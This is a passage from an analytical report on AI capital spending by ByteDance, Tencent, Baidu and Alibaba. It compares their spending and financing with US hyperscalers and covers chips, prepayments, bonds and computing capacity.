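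Washington has more direct leverage over these sites. Their appeal is access to Nvidia's best chips, and the United States can block shipments of those chips to any country by refusing a license. It can also restrict which customers the sites' foreign owners may serve. ByteDance is probably at least as exposed as Alibaba to the US rule of November 2026, because so much of its budget was meant for foreign sites. It holds no public results calls, so there is no equivalent of Wu's warning to investors.

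Leasing is also common inside China. ByteDance uses about 20% of the country's data-centre capacity, most of it rented from other operators, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). SemiAnalysis puts the national total at more than 24 gigawatts, so ByteDance's share is nearly 5 gigawatts. ByteDance's budget excludes the landlords' construction costs unless it chooses to count leased assets. The landlords need licences from the industry ministry, so officials could restrict ByteDance's capacity without dealing with ByteDance.

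### Its own chips

ByteDance is trying to buy fewer standard chips. The Information reported in May 2026 that the company was developing accelerators for inference (running a trained model to answer users). *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance is also designing a central processor for early 2027 with the American chip designer Qualcomm. Qualcomm is to help it secure production capacity at a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. In a separate deal, Qualcomm will supply millions of custom AI chips for ByteDance's agent software, according to GMT8 Press.

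Custom chips can be cheaper to run than general-purpose accelerators because they need to support only a narrow range of work. They would make ByteDance less dependent on Nvidia, but it would still rely on an American company as long as Qualcomm supplies the chips and provides access to the foundry. Alibaba is further along with its own accelerators.

### What the machines do

Much of ByteDance's computing runs existing products. Recommendation models choose videos for users of Douyin and TikTok, and related systems place advertisements and screen content. Doubao, its chatbot, had more than 100 million users in China by late 2025. A paid version for office work, Doubao Work, followed in June 2026. ByteDance's Seedance models are among the world's leading video generators. Companies rent ByteDance's models through its cloud service, Volcano Engine.

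ByteDance keeps most of its models closed, unlike its main Chinese rivals. These models usually have to run on machines that ByteDance owns or rents, whereas customers can download an open model and run it on any suitable server. Success with business customers therefore adds to ByteDance's computing bill. In 2026 the company combined Doubao, Volcano Engine and its workplace software, Feishu, to win more of those customers. Chief executive Liang Rubo told staff in August that more than 90% of Feishu's new customers were also buying its AI products. Caixin reported that month that ByteDance now defines its core businesses as AI, information platforms and transaction services.

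There is no public data on how ByteDance divides its machines between these products and research. The research team, Seed, has about 1,000 researchers and engineers under Wu Yonghui, whom ByteDance hired from Google DeepMind in 2025. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that Seed was training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. That would make it similar in size to Anthropic's largest model. In October Seed set up a separate safety and alignment department, reportedly the first at a large Chinese AI lab, with about ten core researchers.

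### AGI as the stated aim

On 5 December 2026 Zhu Wenjia, who leads work on the later stages of training at Seed, gave a rare public account of its strategy. In the speech, printed in 财联社's *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (2026), Zhu said ByteDance had committed itself to pursuing AGI. Zhu hoped AGI would cure diseases and uncover new laws of physics.

Zhu admitted that Seed was well behind the leading American laboratories. Those laboratories may be training on nearly 200 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), several times as many as Chinese companies use, and AI models may have written at least half of them. Producing 100 trillion usable tokens this way could mean generating 1,000 trillion and discarding the rest, so a developer needs a great deal of computing power before the main training run begins.

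In November, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the AI team he thought the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not catch up before 2029 or 2030. According to Bloomberg's sources, he also said that Seed's training data were several orders of magnitude smaller than those of its top American rivals. Zhu's "several times" is more plausible, since even two orders of magnitude would leave Seed with about 2 trillion tokens, far too few for a model of the size it is reportedly training.

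Zhu said that Seed had already trained the Seed-OSS series of models on Chinese chips in 2025, and that domestic chips might become crucial for large training runs. If they do, more of ByteDance's research could move to machines inside China, within the state's reach. For now, ByteDance's strategy is to concentrate computing power on its next model. It has not invested in any other developer of general-purpose models, because Zhu thinks the largest gains come only to those who put all their resources into one effort. The same reasoning could support a national programme, but joining one would require ByteDance to give up the independence Zhu was defending.

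Seed also refuses to use distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, even though Zhu called it the quickest way to a capable model. Yicai's *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* (2026) reports that Liang used the August staff meeting to deny rumours that outside pressure had forced this choice. He said the company wanted its researchers to master the fundamentals, which he considered essential for reaching AGI. A chief executive would probably deny such pressure whether or not it existed. But ByteDance openly accepts that the policy will leave it behind DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in the short term, and Zhu defended it on technical grounds, saying that distilled data raise a model's scores so quickly that researchers can no longer tell whether their own earlier training was any good.

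## Tencent and Baidu: a late surge and a small budget

Tencent and Baidu publish quarterly accounts, as Alibaba does. From April to December 2025, Tencent's capital spending was barely half of Alibaba's. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 81.4 billion yuan ($12 billion), 61% more than Alibaba's. Baidu's capital spending that quarter was 7.3 billion yuan.

### Tencent's first surge and the 2025 guidance

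Tencent's capex was about 24 billion yuan in 2023, the year it launched its large language model, Hunyuan. It then had more cash than it wanted to invest. Tencent (2024) announced that it would raise its share buybacks from HK$49 billion in 2023 to more than HK$100 billion in 2024.

Tencent's capital spending more than tripled in 2024, to 76.8 billion yuan ($11.5 billion), according to its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). The company still spent more on buying back its own shares that year, about 100 billion yuan, than on equipment and buildings.

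Tencent spent 36.6 billion yuan, nearly half of its 2024 total, in the last three months of the year. Executives said they had bought more AI chips that quarter to meet growing demand, according to Bloomberg's *Tencent quickens AI spending after sales grew fastest since 2023* (2025). This first surge came before the start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and set off a race among Chinese firms. It also came before Xi Jinping met Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, and other entrepreneurs in February, so it was not a response to anything Xi asked of them there.

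In March 2025 Tencent announced that it would spend a "low teens" percentage of that year's revenue on capex. Capex had already been 11.6% of revenue in 2024, so Tencent could meet the target by raising capex little faster than revenue, though Bloomberg described the plan as a sharp increase in spending. Tencent fell short of the target. Its 2025 capex was 79.2 billion yuan, 3% more than the year before and 10.5% of revenue. At 12% of revenue, it would have been 90 billion yuan.

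| Quarter ending | Capex (billion yuan) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 36.6 | 21% |
| March 2025 | 27.5 | 15% |
| June 2025 | 19.1 | 10% |
| September 2025 | 13.0 | 7% |
| December 2025 | 19.6 | 10% |
| March 2026 | 31.9 | 16% |
| June 2026 | 52.8 | 26% |
| September 2026 | 81.4 | 39% |

### Why spending fell in 2025

Tencent's capex reached its low point in the third quarter of 2025, when it fell 24% on the year to 13.0 billion yuan. Zhang and Zheng (2025) reported in *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* that managers, pressed by analysts on the results call, cited a change in the supply of AI chips, not in strategy. The president, Martin Lau, said Tencent had a sizable reserve of top accelerators, enough for the models it was training. The purchases of late 2024 probably supplied part of that reserve.

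According to iTiger's summary of the call, *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves* (2025), managers said Tencent had enough chips for its own needs, but the shortage somewhat limited revenue from renting computing power to outside customers. The same summary says the fall looked steeper in capex than in cash payments because Tencent usually pays for servers 60 days after receiving them. It therefore paid out about 20 billion yuan in the quarter, much of it presumably for machines that had arrived in the spring.

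Tencent could have afforded more capex. Tencent (2025) reported free cash flow of 58.5 billion yuan for the quarter, more than four times its capex, and net cash (cash and similar holdings minus debt) rose by almost 28 billion yuan in three months. Research spending grew by 28% over the year, mostly for AI projects and staff. Alibaba's capex was falling in the same months, which also fits an industry-wide shortage of accelerators, but it fell more slowly, and Alibaba had its own accelerators to fall back on.

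"Supply" is vague here, because both governments were restricting Nvidia's sales to China by then. iTiger's *Tencent Posts Strong Profit, Revenue Growth on Game Demand, AI Push*, a Dow Jones story, mentions the fall in capex alongside the security concerns that Chinese authorities had raised. If those concerns kept Tencent from buying chips, the authorities in effect vetoed some of its spending, but they did not direct the money elsewhere. In the next quarter Tencent spent 19.6 billion yuan buying back its own shares, as much as it spent on capex.

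### The third quarter of 2026

Tencent's capex then grew for four quarters in a row. In the first nine months of 2026 it totaled 166 billion yuan ($25 billion), more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Third-quarter capex was 81.4 billion yuan, 527% more than a year earlier and far above the 55.4 billion analysts had expected.

The 527% increase is correct but flattering, because it compares the highest quarter with the lowest. Capex was up 123% from its previous peak in the last quarter of 2024. The 81.4 billion figure is the value of what Tencent acquired in the quarter. Tencent's results announcement of 18 November 2026 defines it as covering mainly computer equipment, software, data centres, land, offices and intellectual property other than media content.

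The cash figures look quite different. 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026) gives Tencent's own breakdown for the September quarter, and Tencent (2026) lists the same items for the June quarter.

| Billion yuan | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex recorded | 52.8 | 81.4 |
| Cash from operations, after compute prepayments | 52.7 | 2.6 |
| Capex paid in cash | −59.3 | −65.1 |
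| Media content paid | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Lease payments | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| Free cash flow | −13.8 | −69.1 |
| Free cash flow without compute prepayments | 37.6 | 16.9 |
| Compute prepayments (difference of the last two) | 51.4 | 86.0 |

Tencent does not disclose its compute prepayments in this breakdown, but it reports free cash flow with and without them. In the September quarter, free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan with the prepayments and plus 16.9 billion without them, so the prepayments must have been 86.0 billion yuan ($13 billion). 凤凰网's *腾讯日赚近7亿元，股价跌回去年初* (2026) makes the same calculation and notes that the prepayments exceeded Tencent's entire capex for the quarter. Capex therefore made up less than half of the combined cash outlay.

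Adding the 86.0 billion in prepayments to the 81.4 billion in capex can count the same servers twice. If Tencent prepays 10 billion yuan for servers in June and receives them in September, the 10 billion appears in prepayments for the June quarter and the servers enter capex at their full value in the September quarter. Tencent's managers recommended the cash capex figure of 65 billion for this reason, according to 东方财富网. Cash capex and prepayments together were 151 billion yuan ($23 billion) in the September quarter and 262 billion over six months. Some of that paid for offices and other things unrelated to AI, so these totals are upper limits on AI spending.

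It is less clear exactly what Tencent prepaid for. The company says the money supports its Hy models (the current name of the Hunyuan line), its AI products and its cloud customers. The contracts could be for equipment, which would later count as capex, or for rented capacity, which would not. On Tencent's balance sheet, long-term prepayments, deposits and similar assets grew from 24.5 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 91.2 billion in June 2026. Companies do not expect to use up these assets within a year, so much of the money has probably bought computing power for 2027 and later.

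Such contracts also make the budget less flexible. If the government wanted to redirect Tencent's spending in 2027, suppliers would already have part of the money. The government could ask Tencent to use the computing power differently once it was delivered, but could not easily recover the money.

### What Tencent plans until 2028

On the November 2026 results call, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said prepayments had been abnormally high in the previous two quarters and would fall now that the company had signed the long-term contracts it wanted. Tencent may even get money back in some quarters, because some prepaid contracts have been cancelled after circumstances changed. 东方财富网 does not identify the contracts. The US rule on foreign data centres, published two days earlier, is an obvious possible cause.

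Cash capex is separate from prepayments, although Yicai's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) uses "prepayments" as another word for it. Mitchell expected cash capex to stay near its peak through 2027, fluctuating between quarters, and then decline. At 65 billion yuan a quarter, it would total 260 billion yuan ($39 billion) a year. Total spending could still fall in 2027 if prepayments drop. With prepayments of 20 billion yuan a quarter, for example, Tencent's cash outlay on capex and computing power would be about a third lower than in mid-2026.

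Lau gave several reasons for the later decline. He said Tencent is building mainly to launch new AI businesses and can keep using the same machines to train later models. He also expected equipment prices to stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028, while computing efficiency doubles every year. As at Alibaba, part of the 2026 surge therefore reflects high prices, but Tencent has not said how much.

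So far, the US rule has affected training more than spending. Lau said it had reduced the advanced computing power that Chinese firms can rent or build abroad, and that Tencent's next model might take longer as a result. 郑 (2026) reports in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* that Mitchell had seen no harm to the cloud business yet. Domestic chips already run Tencent's smaller Hy4 flash model efficiently, and the company keeps adding capacity from Chinese suppliers.

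Tencent's urgency comes partly from demand for its products. WorkBuddy, its AI agent for office work, has more than ten million daily users, who together consume over 100 trillion tokens a day. WorkBuddy's revenue in the September quarter was more than five times the previous quarter's. Tencent's cloud revenue grew by 35% over the year. Pony Ma has called the investment a question of survival, arguing that the AI revolution will overturn any company that stays out of it.

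The revenue remains small next to the cost. In November, WorkBuddy was bringing in revenue at a rate of a little over $500 million (about 3.4 billion yuan) a year. Tencent's adjusted operating profit in the September quarter was 68.1 billion yuan. Without its new AI products it would have been 83.3 billion, so they reduced profit by about 15 billion in three months. The effect on the balance sheet was larger. Tencent went from net cash of 147 billion yuan in March 2026 to net debt of 14 billion by September, though a dividend of 42 billion accounts for part of the change.

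### Baidu: a small budget for a small company

In March 2023, Baidu became the first of China's large internet companies to present a rival to ChatGPT, and it had already been developing self-driving cars and AI chips for years. Yet its capex fell from roughly 11 billion yuan in 2023 to 8 billion in 2024, while Tencent's tripled. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 3.4 billion, excluding the video-streaming subsidiary iQiyi, according to 凤凰网. Quarterly capex then rose to 11.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and fell to 7.3 billion in the third.

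Baidu spent 18.7 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in those two quarters of 2026, about a seventh of what Tencent spent. It spent so much less because it has become a much smaller company than the others, with quarterly revenue of about 25 billion yuan excluding iQiyi, compared with Tencent's 207 billion. As a share of revenue, Baidu's spending was higher, at 37% compared with Tencent's 33%.

Baidu's core business is also shrinking. Its advertising revenue fell 22% to 11.9 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. Baidu blames a weak economy, stronger competition and its own decision to put users' experience of AI search ahead of short-term income. A search engine that answers questions directly leaves less room for advertisements. Morningstar's *Baidu Profit Misses as It Searches for New Growth Driver* (2026) describes Baidu as a company once ranked with Alibaba and Tencent that now needs a new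 source of growth.

Baidu's cloud business has filled the gap in revenue but not in profit. Cloud infrastructure revenue rose 94% to 8.2 billion yuan, including a near tripling of revenue from renting out AI chips. But Baidu has to buy chips and pay for electricity before it can sell this service. Its gross margin outside iQiyi fell from 47.3% to 39.4% in a year, and adjusted operating profit was 1.7 billion yuan, less than half the previous quarter's and one-fortieth of Tencent's.

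Baidu's operations outside iQiyi brought in 2.6 billion yuan of cash in the quarter, but capex left its free cash flow at minus 4.7 billion, following minus 8.3 billion the quarter before. Its bank borrowing rose from about 26 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 51 billion in September. Leased assets on its balance sheet also rose by 16 billion yuan, to 25 billion, but Baidu has not disclosed what it is leasing. If it is data-centre space or servers, Baidu's computing power has grown much faster than its capex suggests.

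Baidu is cautious about spending despite its large savings. It held 276.6 billion yuan ($41 billion) in cash and investments at the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026), more than five times its bank borrowing. That could cover its negative free cash flow for about ten years at the rate of the last two quarters. Instead of building faster, Baidu has spent $373 million on its own shares in 2026 and plans its first dividend. Its finance chief, He Haijian, promises to allocate capital carefully and focus on returns.

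The returns so far give He some reason to be careful. Revenue from AI applications was flat over the year at 2.6 billion yuan. Some investors think Baidu's Ernie models have fallen behind those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The preview of Ernie 5.5 Flash in November met a muted response, although Baidu cites a web programming ranking that places the model second among open models worldwide. Such investments can also lose value quickly. In the third quarter of 2025 Baidu wrote down long-lived assets, a category that includes servers and data centres, by 16.2 billion yuan, nearly five times its capex in that quarter.

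Baidu has an advantage over Tencent in its chip unit, Kunlunxin, which designs the Kunlun accelerators that Baidu uses in its own data centres and sells to others. 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026) reports that Baidu expects the next one, the M100, to be ready for mass production by the end of 2026. As with Alibaba's T-Head, the group's own chips should enter capex at roughly their production cost. Kunlunxin, too, filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in January 2026.

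### Whether officials set the pace

Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all spent heavily in the second quarter of 2026. An instruction from Beijing could have caused that, but so could the demand for AI agents and the higher component prices that all three faced. An instruction is a weaker explanation for the following quarter, when Tencent's capex rose by another 54% while Alibaba's fell by 25% and Baidu's by 36%. Delivery schedules probably explain part of the difference. The firms' prospects also diverged, with use of one Tencent product growing very fast while Baidu's advertising sales fell. If officials had set a minimum, it was low enough for Baidu to cut its spending by more than a third.

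Neither company attributes its spending to a state instruction, and neither do the journalists and analysts who covered their results. The closest any of them comes is the Dow Jones remark about security concerns in 2025, which would explain lower spending, not higher. Even in a comment for Securities Daily, which belongs to a state newspaper group, Xie Ruolin treats the AI investment of Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba as a business decision, arguing that calling an investment strategic does not excuse a company from earning a return on it.

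As with Alibaba, this silence is only weak evidence. But Tencent separately lists its spending on the social programmes it pledged in 2021 and excludes it from adjusted profit. It does not do this for AI spending, so the cost of Hy and WorkBuddy reduces the adjusted profit by which investors judge the company.

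## How the total compares with US spending and how it is paid for

The four Chinese firms will probably spend $108 billion to $148 billion on capital projects in 2026. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, or five to seven times as much. The Chinese range is wide because reports of ByteDance's budget differ by $40 billion.

### Yearly totals

| Capex, billion dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
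|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (years from April) | n/a | 13 | 19 | 35 (est.) | more, no figure |
| ByteDance | n/a | 12 (est.) | 22 (press reports) | 30–70 (press reports) | 100 (under discussion) |
| Tencent | 4 | 11 | 12 | 37 (est.) | about 39 in cash (est.) |
| Baidu | 2 | 1 | 2 (est.) | 6 (est.) | no figure |
| Four Chinese firms | n/a | 37 (est.) | 55 (est.) | 108–148 (est.) | n/a |
| Amazon | 53 (est.) | 84 | 135 | 220 | "meaningfully more" |
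| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 | no figure |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 92 | 195–205 | significantly more |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | no figure |
| Four US firms | 155 | 251 | 416 | 720–740 | about 1,000 (est.) |

Rounding explains small differences between the rows and the totals. Alibaba's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. BOFIT's figure of 126 billion yuan for the year to March 2026 equals the sum of Alibaba's four quarterly figures, which supports the one that was in doubt. The 2026 estimates assume that Alibaba spends as much from October to March as it did in the previous six months, and that Tencent's fourth quarter matches its third. The estimates for Baidu are twice its combined spending in the second and third quarters of each year.

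The US figures for 2025 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and most of those for 2023 and 2024 are calculated from its growth rates. Amazon's 2023 figure is the four-firm total in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) minus the other three firms' spending. The 2026 figures are the companies' latest guidance, which Fitzgerald collected in *Follow the CAPEX* after the October results. Microsoft had just cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering data-centre capacity late. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

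Oracle, the fifth large US builder, spends much less than the other four. It spent about $7 billion in its financial year to May 2024 and $21 billion in the next. Voronoi puts the five firms' combined capex at $448 billion in calendar 2025, which leaves roughly $32 billion for Oracle. But Oracle's capex was large relative to its revenue, at 58% compared with 18% at Amazon, according to Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*.

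Companies also define capex differently. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, Microsoft counts equipment it acquires through finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for, while Alphabet and Oracle count only cash payments. Microsoft's cash capex in 2025 was $83 billion, $35 billion less than the figure in the table, a difference larger than Alibaba's and Tencent's capex combined. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery vans. Its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026.

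Outside estimates of the Chinese companies' capital spending in 2025 are fairly close. UBS Securities expected the leading internet companies to spend about 400 billion yuan ($60 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*. The fund manager Capital Group, cited in The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026), estimates $57 billion, and the rating agency Moody's estimates $65 billion. Their forecasts for 2026 are further apart, with Capital Group expecting $118 billion and Moody's about $140 billion.

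On Capital Group's figures, the ratio of US to Chinese spending falls from 7.5 in 2025 to 6.7 in 2026. The ratio in the table also falls, from about 7.5 to between five and seven. The dollar gap still grows, from $361 billion to roughly $600 billion, because US firms started from a much higher level of spending. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, Moody's expects Chinese capex to reach $165 billion in 2027 and capex at six US hyperscalers to approach $1 trillion.

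### What Rhodium counted

The most widely quoted Chinese total is higher than Capital Group's and covers more companies. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study by Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, forecasts AI infrastructure capex of 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, up 103% from 2025. For 2027 it forecasts growth of 39%, to more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($193 billion). The growth rate and the dollar figure both imply a total close to 1.3 trillion yuan.

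Tian and Wright attribute the 2026 total to 13 listed companies. Three are hyperscalers: Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Four are telecoms businesses, namely the equipment maker Huawei and the state-owned operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. The rest are two AI laboratories, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, and four independent data-centre operators, GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei. (Huawei publishes accounts but is not in fact listed.)

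ByteDance is not among the 13, but Tian and Wright name its increased budget as the largest contributor to growth in 2026, so the 932 billion yuan must include ByteDance. They probably used a figure close to the $70 billion (469 billion yuan) that ByteDance was discussing in May, because a budget of 200 billion yuan would have added only 50 billion to its 2025 spending, less than Tencent was already adding.

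A large part of the Rhodium total therefore depends on a plan that ByteDance has never confirmed. If the company spends 200 billion yuan, the total for 2026 drops to about 663 billion yuan ($99 billion) and the growth rate falls from 103% to 44%. The 2027 forecast has the same weakness, since more than half of that year's increase would come from ByteDance spending $100 billion. The forecast was also made before the US rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres, after which Alibaba warned that it might build less than planned.

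Private firms do most of the spending. Rhodium's growth rate implies a total of about 459 billion yuan in 2025, close to the 490 billion forecast in China Banking News for the technology giants and state operators together. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu spent about 370 billion yuan that year, which leaves about 90 billion, or a fifth of the total, for Huawei, the three state-owned operators and smaller companies. The remainder is probably larger, because the 370 billion includes offices and warehouses that Rhodium would not count as AI infrastructure.

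Rhodium estimates US data-centre investment at around $800 billion in 2026 and China's build-out at 15 to 20% of that. Its central figure for China works out at 17%, or 12% with the lower ByteDance budget. According to The Bamboo Works, Goldman Sachs also estimated 15 to 20% in late 2025, when it expected China's internet companies to invest just over $70 billion in 2026. Expectations for both countries have roughly doubled since then.

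### What a dollar of capex buys

The same amount of money buys different amounts of computing power in China and the US. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators (a 2022 model) that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Its estimates for three data centres, made between August and November 2026 from satellite images and other evidence, illustrate the difference.

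| Site | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Estimated cost | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 | $35.8 billion | 0.85 kW |
| VNET Bayin, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 221 | $8.4 billion | 1.8 kW |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 170 | $6.4 billion | 2.1 kW |

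Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* covers an American site that belongs to SpaceXAI. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Huawei Horinger* cover Chinese sites, and ByteDance possibly owns and uses the chips at the VNET site. Dividing cost by computing power gives $32,000 per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2, $68,000 at the VNET site and $79,000 at Horinger. All three sites come to about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch AI seems to have applied one rate to both countries. The figures are good evidence that Huawei's chips need more than twice as much electricity for the same computation. Because they don't show what anyone paid for the chips, they can't establish that a dollar buys less than half as much computing power in China.

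Construction is cheaper in China, at $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt according to *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. That is only about a sixth of a total cost of $38 million per megawatt, so halving it would reduce the total by less than a tenth. Electricity is not part of capex, but its cost affects how much a firm can afford to build. A Chinese operator that needs twice as much power per unit of computing would have to pay half the American electricity price to have the same electricity bill for the same amount of computing.

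Chip prices matter more, and scarcity has driven some of them very high. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (Stan, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that sellers on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, have asked nearly $3 million for an Nvidia DGX B300 server, about eight times the US price. A large firm with an approved supply would pay far less, so the price reflects the shortage but is a poor guide to Alibaba's costs. Goldman Sachs estimates that Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50 to 75% of their capex on foreign chips. As domestic chips replace these, the computing power that the same budget buys will depend more on the performance of Huawei's or T-Head's chips and less on that of Nvidia's.

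Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. That is about a sevenfold gap, and the four US firms also spent about seven times as much as the four Chinese firms in 2024 and 2025 combined. The comparison is loose because the 10% includes machines owned by Huawei and the state-owned operators, and both countries' companies also keep servers abroad.

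Smuggled chips may make up roughly a third of China's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's total would then be about two million, less than half of the roughly five million that Epoch AI estimates Google alone owns.

Capacity rented abroad could narrow the gap in computing power considerably, but nobody knows by how much. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to nine million H100-equivalents. Even the lower figure would add about a third to the computing power inside China. The upper figure mostly reflects the US cloud capacity left after American laboratories have taken their share, and Chinese firms are unlikely to rent most of that. The US rule of November 2026 should reduce the amount they rent, so the gap in computing power may widen even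 if the gap in spending does not.

The two countries look much closer when measured by the electrical capacity of their data centres. The International Energy Agency counted 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China at the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). These figures include ordinary servers, and the chips inside a data centre matter more than its power supply. The agency expects 100 gigawatts in the United States and 67 in China in 2030, so the gap would widen from 24 to 33 gigawatts even though China's capacity would grow faster in percentage terms.

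### Profits, bonds, shares and loans

Capex has outgrown cash flow in both countries. According to Rhodium, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter it was minus 108 billion yuan ($16 billion), and Tencent's prepayments for compute caused most of the drop. The combined free cash flow of the five US firms fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, and that Amazon's was minus $42 billion over twelve months.

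The US firms have covered the difference mainly by borrowing from investors. They raised a net $90 billion from debt in 2025 and $163 billion in the first half of 2026, most of it from long-term bonds. Alphabet sold a 100-year bond, and investors offered ten times the amount it wanted to raise.

They also commit to future rent. Moody's counted $1.2 trillion of data-centre lease commitments at six US companies, according to Caixin Global, including more than $820 billion for leases that had not yet begun. Meta, for example, is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas and will rent them from 2028 and 2029, which keeps much of the expense out of its current capex.

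Chinese firms have less access to this kind of finance. Tian and Wright conclude that these firms rely heavily on new shares and bank loans and "have not yet turned to bond financing". Alibaba's August 2026 share sale and ByteDance's $29.6 billion loan are examples. Nearly 30 banks took part in the loan, and sources told Reuters that the money was mainly for AI and for projects outside China, according to Channel Insider's *ByteDance Secures $29.6B Loan to Support Global AI Expansion* (2026).

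Rhodium is right that bonds pay for a large part of the American build-out and only a small part of the Chinese one, although its claim about bonds is wrong if taken literally. Baidu sold 10 billion yuan of bonds outside mainland China in March 2025. In September Tencent sold 9 billion yuan of bonds, and Alibaba sold $3.2 billion of convertible notes, which are bonds that investors can exchange for shares. Alibaba earmarked about 80% of its proceeds for cloud infrastructure, so that sale was clearly meant to finance AI. Together the three sales raised about $6 billion, compared with the US firms' $163 billion in six months.

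Moody's expects Chinese firms to sell more bonds abroad, in dollars and yuan. US firms have an advantage in borrowing because the US market for highly rated corporate debt is deeper. Chinese companies' shares also trade at lower multiples of earnings than those of US companies, so raising the same sum means selling a larger stake.

State control over credit now matters more because none of the three listed firms covered its spending from cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. It still gives officials little leverage over Alibaba and Baidu, which together hold about 765 billion yuan ($114 billion) in cash and investments. Tencent now has slight net debt, but its operations brought in nearly 89 billion yuan in the quarter before prepayments, more than its capex. Moody's thinks that both the Chinese and the US firms can keep up elevated spending for 12 to 24 months without serious damage to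 their credit. After that, lenders and the officials who supervise Chinese banks could have more influence over that spending.

Direct state money is unlikely to fill the gap. Tian and Wright expect state-led investment to stay concentrated on chips rather than go to the laboratories that train leading models. The national AI fund launched in 2025 has 60 billion yuan ($9 billion), about 6% of what Rhodium expects companies to spend in 2026 alone.

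### What the models earn

Sales of AI models pay for very little of the hardware. Rhodium estimated annual recurring revenue (a recent month's subscription and similar income multiplied by twelve) at about $10.7 billion for all Chinese models, less than 8% of the year's capex. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) attributes about $4 billion of this to ByteDance, $2.4 billion to Alibaba, $1.8 billion to Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), $1 billion to Moonshot, $800 million to MiniMax and $500 million to DeepSeek. OpenAI had $40 billion and Anthropic had $65 billion.

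The two American companies earn ten times as much as all the Chinese developers combined, but their $105 billion is only about 13% of the $800 billion that Rhodium estimates for US data-centre investment. Relative to hardware spending, the Chinese developers still earn less than the American companies, but the gap is much smaller than tenfold.

Model revenue is also a narrow measure of the return, since the same servers support older businesses such as advertising. But those businesses depend on Chinese households, whose spending is growing more slowly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the New York Times that the firms seemed to be "running on a treadmill" that was speeding up.

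Raising money from shareholders has become harder as well. By 20 November 2026 the STAR 50, an index of companies on Shanghai's technology exchange, had fallen 43% since late July. The fall affects start-ups that rent machines from Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, though the index does not include those three companies, whose shares trade in Hong Kong and New York. DeepSeek was preparing to list on the Shanghai exchange at a reported valuation of 163 times its annual revenue, compared with 21 times for Anthropic. US investors were nervous too. Alphabet lost almost 13% of its market value, or $500 billion, in one day after its October results, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

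### Money or chips

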